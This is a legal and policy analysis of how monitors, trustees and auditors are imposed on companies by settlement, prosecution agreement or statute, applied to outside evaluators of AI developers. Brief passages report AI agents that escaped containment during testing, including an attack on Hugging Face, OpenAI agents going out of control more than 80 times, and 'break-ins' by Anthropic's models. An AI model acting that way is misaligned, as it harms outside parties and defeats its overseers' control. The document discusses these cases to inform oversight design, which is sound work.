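Monitoring trustees are still common in EU competition cases because companies agree to them. Regulation 1/2003, which replaced Regulation 17 in May 2004, lets a company under investigation offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. Companies also offer commitments to get mergers approved, such as a promise to sell a factory, and a trustee then monitors the sale.

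The company usually proposes the trustee, the Commission approves the choice, and the company pays. This arrangement has most of the features that the court struck down in 2007, including access to staff and records. But here the company consents, so the trustee's access comes from the company's own promise and the Commission doesn't have to delegate any of its powers.

Microsoft has since accepted a trustee of this kind. It promised to sell its Office software without the Teams messaging application and to help competing applications work with its products, and the Commission made these commitments binding in September 2025. The trustee monitors them for up to 10 years and mediates if a competitor complains that Microsoft has not shared what it should. Disputes that the trustee can't settle go to fast-track arbitration.

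Companies usually consent under pressure. A company that offers no commitments may be found to have broken the law and fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can fine a company up to the same amount for breaking a commitment, without having to prove the original abuse. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show about 15 million Windows users a promised screen offering a choice of web browsers. No trustee monitored that commitment. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports, and the screen was missing for 14 months, although testing a new copy of Windows during that time would probably have revealed the problem.

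An AI developer under investigation by the European Commission could offer to appoint a trustee to check that it runs certain tests before each release. The trustee would have real access and would report to the regulator, but could hold back a model only if the developer's commitment gave the trustee that power.

### How a monitor enters a deferred prosecution agreement

American prosecutors also rely on consent, backed by the threat of a criminal trial. They charged HSBC, for example, with failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it and with handling payments for countries under American sanctions. Under an agreement in December 2012, they suspended the case for five years, and the bank admitted the facts, agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, and accepted a monitor, Michael Cherkasky, who had once run investigations for the Manhattan district attorney.

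The agreement sets out the monitor's task, access and term. Under the Justice Department's usual procedure, the company proposes about three candidates and can say which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview the candidates, and senior officials in Washington must approve the choice. The company then hires and pays the monitor, but the monitor is not its lawyer or agent.

The monitor reviews the company, writes a report and makes recommendations, typically returning each year to see what has changed. The company normally has a fixed period, often about five months, to adopt each recommendation. If the company thinks a recommendation is too expensive or impractical, it can propose another way to reach the same goal. If the two can't agree, prosecutors decide how much the company's refusal matters. The monitor can't order the company to do anything or punish it.

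Prosecutors can, in effect, do both. The agreement typically gives them sole authority to decide whether the company has broken its terms, and if they revive the charges, they can use the facts the company has already admitted. The Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson signed such an agreement over bribery in 2019. Prosecutors later concluded that it had withheld information from them, and in March 2023 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $206 million. Its monitor stayed for an extra year.

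A prosecutor can also decline to act on a monitor's findings. Cherkasky found in early 2015 that HSBC was improving too slowly, but the Justice Department did not pursue the charges, and it dropped them when the agreement expired in December 2017.

### What a judge can do with the agreement

A deferred prosecution agreement goes to a judge because of the Speedy Trial Act, which sets deadlines for bringing criminal defendants to trial. The court must approve suspending those deadlines while the company proves its good behavior. Congress had individual offenders in mind when it wrote this provision. A Senate committee report quoted in the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017) describes programs in which defendants, many of them first offenders, went through rehabilitation in return for having their charges dropped.

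John Gleeson, the judge in HSBC's case, approved the agreement in 2013 and thought that doing so gave him a continuing role. He claimed "supervisory authority" over how the parties carried it out, according to *Second Circuit Limits Judicial Scrutiny of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Savarese, Levene and colleagues, 2017). He told the parties to file quarterly reports and keep him informed of significant developments for as long as the case was open, according to his 2016 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York.

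When Cherkasky finished his January 2015 report, Gleeson had the government file all of it, under seal. That November, Hubert Dean Moore Jr. wrote to ask for a copy. Moore, who had no lawyer, was in a mortgage dispute with HSBC and thought the report would support his complaint to a consumer regulator, according to Paul, Weiss. Gleeson treated the letter as a formal motion. He ruled that the public had a constitutional right to see the report and ordered its release with some parts removed. HSBC and the government both appealed.

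The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson in July 2017. Before considering the report, it asked whether he had authority to supervise the agreement, and it rejected both possible grounds, the court's inherent authority and the Speedy Trial Act (Cleary Gottlieb 2017). The Constitution leaves the decision to prosecute to the executive branch, and courts presume that prosecutors act properly unless there is reason to think otherwise. A judge can check that an agreement is a genuine attempt to reform the defendant and not a way to avoid the trial deadlines. Gleeson had gone further by monitoring the prosecution without evidence of misconduct by prosecutors.

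The ruling on the report depended on whether it was a "judicial document", which the public has a presumptive right to see. Patterson Belknap, drawing on an earlier case, defines this as a document relevant to the court's work and useful in it. Since Gleeson had no supervising to do, Cherkasky's report was not relevant to his work, and filing it with the court did not change that.

A judge may still step in if evidence of misconduct turns up. The Second Circuit gave the example of a letter from a whistleblower, Courthouse News reported. Judge Rosemary Pooler agreed with the result but called on Congress to change the law. The D.C. Circuit had reached a similar position in 2016 in *Fokker Services* (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur 2017, *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*). The trial judge in that case had rejected an agreement as too lenient, and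 the appeals court held that this was not his decision to make.

HSBC's monitor, Cherkasky, had less power to inform the public than METR has at Anthropic. His findings went to the bank and the authorities, and outsiders saw only a short summary. A journalist could ask the government for such a report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has exemptions for confidential business information and law enforcement records. Anyone negotiating a settlement that puts a monitor inside an AI developer should therefore require a public report in the agreement, because a judge is unlikely to be able to add one later.

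### Who gets a monitor, from 2008 to 2025

Justice Department policy, rather than any statute, sets out when prosecutors should ask for a monitor. That policy has changed with nearly every administration since 2008.

The Justice Department issued its first general policy on corporate monitors after an embarrassing appointment. In 2007, Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose the firm of John Ashcroft, a former attorney general and his former boss, to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million for 18 months of work. In March 2008, Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued nine principles to prevent a repeat. Prosecutors had to weigh a monitor's benefits against the cost and the effect on the business. They could no longer choose a monitor alone, and the deputy attorney general's office had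 to approve the choice. The principles also called for the monitor's task to be no broader than necessary to prevent the same misconduct from recurring. A 2010 memorandum by Gary Grindler, then the acting deputy attorney general, added a tenth principle on how prosecutors could help resolve disputes between a monitor and a company.

Under Morford's principles, a monitor was one option among several. In October 2018, Brian Benczkowski, who headed the department's Criminal Division, told prosecutors to favor a monitor only where there was a clear need and a clear benefit relative to the cost. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco withdrew that approach in October 2021. A year later she said there should be no presumption for or against a monitor and listed 10 factors for prosecutors to consider, such as whether the company had reported its own misconduct and whether it had tested its new controls.

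Matthew Galeotti, the head of the Criminal Division, reversed the direction of the policy in a May 2025 memorandum. He told prosecutors to consider how likely the company was to commit another crime that significantly affects American interests, whether another regulator was already overseeing it, and how good its compliance program was. For any monitors they appointed, he wanted a cap on hourly rates, a budget that prosecutors approve in advance, and meetings at least twice a year between the company, the monitor and the government. These terms address real complaints. Apple's objections to Michael Bromwich's bills, for example, would have been weaker if a budget had existed before he started.

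Galeotti also had the division review its existing monitorships one by one. The department had already ended the monitorship of the commodity trader Glencore that March, more than a year early. Glencore had pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and to manipulating fuel prices. By September 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was reportedly negotiating to end its monitorship early too. Ending a monitorship early can be sensible if the company has fixed the problem, but outsiders have little way to tell whether it has, because they normally can't see the monitor's reports.

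Boeing's case shows how little a judge can do when prosecutors agree to drop a monitor. In 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty to deceiving regulators about its 737 MAX aircraft, two of which had crashed, and to accept a monitor for three years. A guilty plea needs a judge's acceptance, and Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it gave him too small a role in choosing the monitor and enforcing its recommendations. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement, with a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor disagreed with the decision but dismissed the charge in November.

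If an AI developer charged under the 2025 policy already had embedded evaluators, it could fairly argue against a monitor. Prosecutors could answer that no federal agency inspects AI developers the way bank examiners inspect banks, so the factor about other regulators favors a monitor. The department would make the decision. Its policies give victims and the public no right to demand a monitor, and a new administration can change those policies with another memorandum.

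### The assessor in Facebook's privacy settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has used settlements to place outside assessors in many companies. Its two settlements with Facebook show how much a settlement's wording can matter.

Under its first settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which became final in 2012, Facebook hired an outside firm to assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period, Facebook knew that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. The assessments gave little warning of the 2018 scandal, partly because an assessor could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said about their own controls.

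In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the first settlement and accepted a stricter one that lasts 20 years. Facebook still proposes and pays the assessor, but the FTC must approve the choice and can have the assessor removed. The assessor has to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on management's statements, and Facebook may not mislead it. The assessor also reports to a committee of independent directors. If Facebook breaks the order, the government can sue for civil penalties, as it did in 2019 over the first settlement.

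The new assessor found more problems than PwC had. In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, citing "gaps and weaknesses" that the assessor had identified. One proposal would have barred Meta (formerly Facebook) from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied with the order and had no material gaps. An AI regulator that wanted to give an outside evaluator a veto could use almost the same wording.

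Meta went to court to dispute the FTC's power to rewrite a settlement over the company's objection. It could also argue that the new term gives a private firm too much of the government's power. A developer that accepted the same term in a settlement would have a much weaker complaint.

### OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware

OpenAI made promises to two state attorneys general without being accused of a crime or an unfair practice. It began as a Delaware nonprofit with its assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object to its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, in return for a set of promises. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which is public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

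The commitment closest to a release veto concerns the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The committee oversees how the whole group develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI promised California that its operating company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions.

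This arrangement fits Delaware law better than a contract with an outside evaluator would. Section 122(18) protects governance agreements with stockholders, and the nonprofit is a stockholder because it owns a special class of stock in the operating company. The operating company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. A stockholder who lost money because the committee delayed a model would have trouble challenging either the contract or the charter requirement.

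The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally asked for a delay twice. Its requests for more information had the same effect on many other occasions, and he said the company had not resisted, according to Not For Private Gain. This partly answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. But Kolter did not publicly explain which models the committee delayed or what it had found, so it is hard to judge how demanding the committee is.

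The committee also has little independence. Kolter can't sit on the operating company's board, although he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. As of September 2026, every other director of the nonprofit sat on both boards, so the other committee members would be halting releases by a company they also help to run. OpenAI had a year to name a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain found that it had not done so after 10 months. The group also found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. Part-time directors without staff will depend for information on the company or on outside evaluators such as Transluce.

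The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the models involved were still being tested. The committee's authority also covers development, so it could have demanded tighter controls on those tests. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

### What the attorneys general may inspect

The undertakings give California a good view of OpenAI's corporate structure and a poor one of its models.

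| What California gets | How it works | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the nonprofit's directors | Members of the Mission & Strategy Committee are available twice a year | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Meetings with the operating company | Senior staff are available every quarter, or more often if needed, and OpenAI provides timely information on operations and progress | Access to models, test records or other employees |
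| Notice of structural changes | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, mission, headquarters or its own special stock rights | Model releases |
| Outside experts | California may hire them at the nonprofit's expense to review material transactions among those changes | Safety testing |
| The committee's approval right | California receives the contract and any material amendments, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | An express right to refuse a change |

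Delaware's published conditions include advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither state can send an examiner into OpenAI under these terms.

California's attorney general can also subpoena records when investigating suspected violations of state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Bonta sued the company that November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few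 dozen messages. If he is right about the subpoenas, even a legal demand for records can produce little for weeks unless a judge enforces it.

### Who can enforce the undertakings

California's memorandum is a contract between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. This gives it better protection than any of the evaluators' agreements have under their published terms, none of which state who may terminate them. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and no judge has entered it as an order. California would therefore have to sue and win an injunction before OpenAI could be in contempt for breaking it.

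If OpenAI released a model that the committee had told it to hold back, the nonprofit could sue under its contract with the operating company and remove that company's directors. If the nonprofit's board did nothing, California could ask the court to enforce the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general could also act, because under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. It would be much harder for either state to act if the committee approved the release, even over an evaluator's strong objection, because the states secured the committee's power to block a release without any promise that it would use that power.

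Outsiders can only ask the attorneys general to act. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta in a letter to evaluate whether OpenAI is keeping to the memorandum and whether its structure guards against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project. An evaluator can also only ask, because it has no rights under the memorandum and a court would probably treat it as an incidental beneficiary at most.

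Bonta's lawsuit could produce stronger oversight. He brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and is asking for an injunction and civil penalties. If he wins, or if OpenAI settles and the judge enters the settlement as an order, he could seek a monitor who has access to OpenAI's tests and reports to a judge.

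## Writing a monitor into a statute

A legislature can impose a monitor on a company that has not agreed to one and has not lost a lawsuit. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to do this to AI developers, with a law requiring the largest ones to hire an outside auditor every year. The European Union's AI Act goes further. The European Commission can send outside experts to examine a model and can then order the developer to take it off the market. Under both laws, the outsiders only investigate and report. The U.S. Constitution may prevent American legislatures from giving them much more power.

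### What legislation can add

A statutory duty to open files and systems to a monitor lasts until the legislature repeals it, and the state can punish a refusal, whereas an evaluator working under contract loses access when the contract ends. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), however, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels hand their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel that objected had no chance to put its case to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. An American AI statute should therefore let a developer contest a demand for access before being punished for refusing, and should provide for a quick decision.

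A statute can also make a developer hire an auditor and can limit who qualifies. These two powers work best together, because without limits on who qualifies, the developer could choose a friendly or incompetent auditor.

Penalties are easier to set by statute than by contract. A legislature can set a $500 million fine for a developer's early release, as long as the fine is not grossly disproportionate to the offense. No court would enforce that sum as a contract term.

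Legislation can also let an official or a judge stop a release. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law could invalidate a veto granted by contract, but it does not prevent a statute from creating one, because a board's authority over the business does not include authority to break the law.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its audit rules cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. From January 1, 2028, each must also hire a third party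 every year to audit whether it has complied.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The framework has to cover models that the developer uses only internally, so the auditor's access should extend to some of the material that OpenAI's current assessors can see but not publish.

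Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The attorney general would probably need another power, such as a subpoena, to see what was removed.

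The auditor checks the developer against the act's requirements and the developer's own framework, but does not have to test any model. A developer with a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report by following it. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the advocacy group Fathom, argues that outside verifiers should examine the models themselves, using their own methods, and compares this to a crash test. An Illinois audit is more modest, but it could still catch a great deal. If a developer skipped a test it had committed to in its framework, an auditor with the unredacted records should find out, and the developer would face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

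The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the audit rules cover, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and an auditor whom the developer shuts out has no claim under the act. The act's list of punishable failures does not include refusing access, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without access is not the audit the act requires. That argument seems good but is untested.

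Illinois gave nobody the power to hold back a model because an auditor thinks it is dangerous. The closest provision is a filing rule that, from January 2027, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the fine for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

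### California and New York

California began by regulating the auditors. SB 813 is one of two bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, and its final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require any developer to use one.

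The first versions of the bill were much more ambitious, as the amendments collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe and to decertify those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A private body could then have put real pressure on a developer even without a veto, because decertification would have removed the developer's legal protection. The obvious danger was that developers would have been buying that protection from bodies competing for their business. Legislators removed both the certification and the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the outcome.

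The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't audit their own work, so Goodfire probably couldn't audit any training controls that it had helped OpenAI build. Auditors' reports must describe any important gaps in the access they received, which turns the disclosure that Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI into a legal duty. However, the auditor owes that report to the company, not the public.

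The registration rule covers anyone who conducts such an audit, even for free. METR could therefore need to register before it checks whether Anthropic follows the safety framework that California already makes the company publish. The state can refer an auditor that breaks the rules to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

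New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and requires no outside audit. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the attorney general a rule to enforce if an evaluator warned that a model was too dangerous to release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing, and the final text relies on disclosure and incident reports. The changes also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

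Two other states have taken smaller steps. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power it lacked in *Microsoft v Commission* by letting it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts can come from the scientific panel that advises the Commission on AI or from elsewhere, but must be independent of every AI provider.

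The Commission would normally start by demanding documents and information from the developer under Article 91. It can order an evaluation under Article 92 if those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, large-scale harm across the EU). It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts do the technical work, while the Commission makes the demand, gives its reasons and defends them in court.

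Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are worded as requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that denies access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum Illinois penalty for a single repeat violation.

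These powers suit a model already on the market better than one about to be released. The Commission has to consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and developers have a right to be heard. It is also unclear whether Article 93 lets the Commission hold back a model that has never been on the European market, since the article refers to restricting, withdrawing and recalling models.

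The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the period before release. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by setting terms that no good evaluator would accept.

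The code also commits signatories not to release a model if they judge its systemic risks to be unacceptable. Each developer makes that judgment using risk criteria it sets itself. A signatory can't be fined merely for breaking the code, but it would then have to show the Commission how else it had met the AI Act's binding duties to evaluate its models and reduce their risks.

| Law | Who is covered | Who appoints and pays | Access compelled | Who can block a model | Maximum penalty | Start date |
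|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit rules: developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | The developer, if it chooses to hire one | None | Nobody | Auditor can lose its designation | State criteria due by January 2028 |
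| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | The law leaves this open | None | Nobody | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | No auditor required | None for an outside auditor | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
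| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; systemic-risk duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The Commission appoints the experts; these articles do not charge the developer | Documents, information and the model, including source code | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement from August 2026 |
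| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The developer appoints; payment left open | Enough for an adequate evaluation, by promise | The developer, under its own criteria | None of its own | Published July 2025 |

### Britain's skilled persons

British financial regulators have used their legal powers to bring in private experts for more than two decades. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a bank or other financial firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions and must approve the reviewer. Since 2013 it has also been able to appoint the reviewer directly, though the firm under review still pays.

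By law, anyone who provides services to the firm must give the reviewer reasonable help, and the regulator can obtain an injunction against a person who refuses. The reviewer reports its findings and recommendations but can't order the firm to do anything. If the report is alarming, the regulator can use its own powers, which include stopping the firm from taking new business. The firm can challenge that decision before a tribunal.

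One weakness of the model is that a reviewer can investigate conduct that the regulator has no power to punish, as happened with Royal Bank of Scotland. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a section 166 report on how the bank had treated small businesses in financial trouble. The consulting firm Promontory delivered it in September 2016 and found that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. The regulator published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018. That July, the regulator announced that it could not discipline the bank, largely because this kind of lending fell outside its rules.

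An AI version would fix both problems in the statute. It would set a deadline for publishing the report, with limited redactions, and give the agency power over everything the reviewer may examine, including models in internal use. The agency could then order a developer to pay for an evaluator from an approved list to answer a narrow question, such as whether the developer can contain its AI agents during testing. An important advantage over the Illinois arrangement is that the evaluator would work for the agency from the start.

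### The bills in Congress

No federal statute requires outside audits of AI developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Fathom, the draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, license private verification organizations to oversee frontier models continuously. If a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the U.S. attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that opted in. The attorneys general could then ask a court for an injunction or penalties.

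Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also create licensed verifiers, who would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support it because the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents largely from the companies involved. They also expect licensing to create a market for evaluators and give insurers a basis for pricing AI risks. Freedman is not a neutral source, since he runs Fathom, which has spent two years promoting this model. His point about disclosure is still strong, because Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's announcement.

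Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals in the weeks around the Great American AI Act's release. Both companies supported outside evaluation, but they disagreed about what should happen after a bad result. The table is based on Fathom's account of the three plans.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What CAISI would set | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Verifiers licensed by CAISI | The required safety outcomes | Only by persuading a court to issue an injunction |
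| Anthropic's framework | Qualified independent evaluators, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | The required safety outcomes | Yes, it could block or deter deployment if an outside assessment found unacceptable risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An auditor that the developer retains | The audit methods | No, its role would be advisory |

Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model even if its auditor and the government had both objected. Anthropic's plan would let the government block the release, a power Anthropic has not offered its own evaluators. Anthropic's two positions are consistent, because a company can reasonably think a democratic government should have a power that it would not give to an evaluator such as METR. Officials could misuse this power, for example to punish a company they dislike. The congressional draft addresses that risk by requiring a judge's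 agreement, which would slow the process somewhat.

Congress does not appear to have passed either bill. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in September that a law was unlikely before the midterm elections and that a divided government would make one harder to pass afterwards. If Congress did act, he would add much of the FRONTIER Act's language to an unpublished draft bill from Senators Thune and Klobuchar. He also describes talks at the Treasury Department about a self-regulatory body for AI, modeled on the one for stockbrokers. Many observers expect the body to be weak if it is created at all.

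Leicht points out that very few evaluators are qualified to do the work that all of these plans require. He thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job and that most of the others are far from it. A statute that required audits next month would therefore produce either long delays or poor audits. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, and the main benefit of that delay may be that it gives more evaluators time to become qualified.

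### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress could override the state laws before the first Illinois audit begins. A 2025 budget bill included a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the federal government has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal law. The argument about federal law is weak while Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

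The Illinois law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets equivalent or stricter standards, including for independent audits. A developer can then comply with Illinois law by following the federal rules. A weaker federal law would not qualify, though Congress could still expressly override the state law. OpenAI has endorsed the template that the three states share as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

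### Private nondelegation

Congress could not simply pass a law giving an evaluator the government's power to stop a release. The Supreme Court set the limit on such delegations in two cases about coal.

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of most miners, fix maximum working hours for the entire industry. Smaller producers had to obey terms that their competitors had negotiated. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests conflicted with those of the people they controlled.

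Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices. Private bodies can therefore do much of the government's work as long as a public official actually controls the result.

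Courts have recently disagreed about how much control is enough. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. When it tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through an expedited process, Alpine sued. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit let FINRA go ahead with its hearing but barred it from expelling the firm until the commission had reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to seek review had run out. A review after the expulsion would probably have come too late, because Alpine would have been out of business.

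If an evaluator's objection blocked a release immediately and an official reviewed it weeks later, the developer could use the Alpine ruling against the evaluator. The evaluator would answer that a short delay does not put a developer out of business, as expulsion does to a brokerage. That is a good distinction, but a legislature can avoid the argument by having the official decide before the objection takes effect.

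In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national rules on doping and track safety in horse racing. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional in 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules itself. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits then upheld the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new rulemaking process but objected to enforcement, because the authority could investigate, charge and punish people before the FTC became involved.

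In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a private company's role in setting what carriers pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the fund, and the company estimates how much money it will need each quarter. Carriers' contributions depend on that estimate, which takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The Court reasoned that the company only advises the FCC, which appoints the company's directors, approves its budget and can revise its figures. The Court then told the appeals courts to reconsider their horse-racing rulings, without indicating which were right.

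The FCC case is encouraging for AI evaluators because it suggests that an official's silence can count as a decision. But finding that a model is too dangerous to release takes much more judgment than forecasting next quarter's spending, and a court could want more evidence that the official had considered such a finding.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also places a similar limit on state legislatures. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for elderly poor people to be built only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property agreed. The neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons or for none, and nobody could review their refusal. Yet in *Cusack v. Chicago* (1917), the Court had upheld a rule that banned billboards on residential blocks unless most of the block's owners agreed.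 The city could ban billboards outright, so the owners were only lifting a lawful ban. State constitutions add their own limits, which vary.

### Where an official must have the last word

None of this applies to a veto that a developer grants by contract or in its charter, because the government delegates no power. Anthropic could lawfully give METR a charter veto that Congress might be unable to grant. A voluntary scheme like Connecticut's is also fairly safe, since a developer that dislikes the verifier can leave the scheme.

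A statute can let a private monitor decide how to test a model, what to conclude and what to publish, subject to rules on secrets. It can probably also let the monitor decide whether a model meets a standard that the legislature or an agency has set, if the standard leaves little room for opinion and the developer can appeal to an official. Private garages do something similar in states such as New York, where a car that fails its annual inspection can't legally stay on the road. The garage only applies the state's safety checklist. AI evaluators have no such checklist yet, and until they do, most findings about dangerous capabilities will involve too much judgment for a monitor to decide compliance this way.

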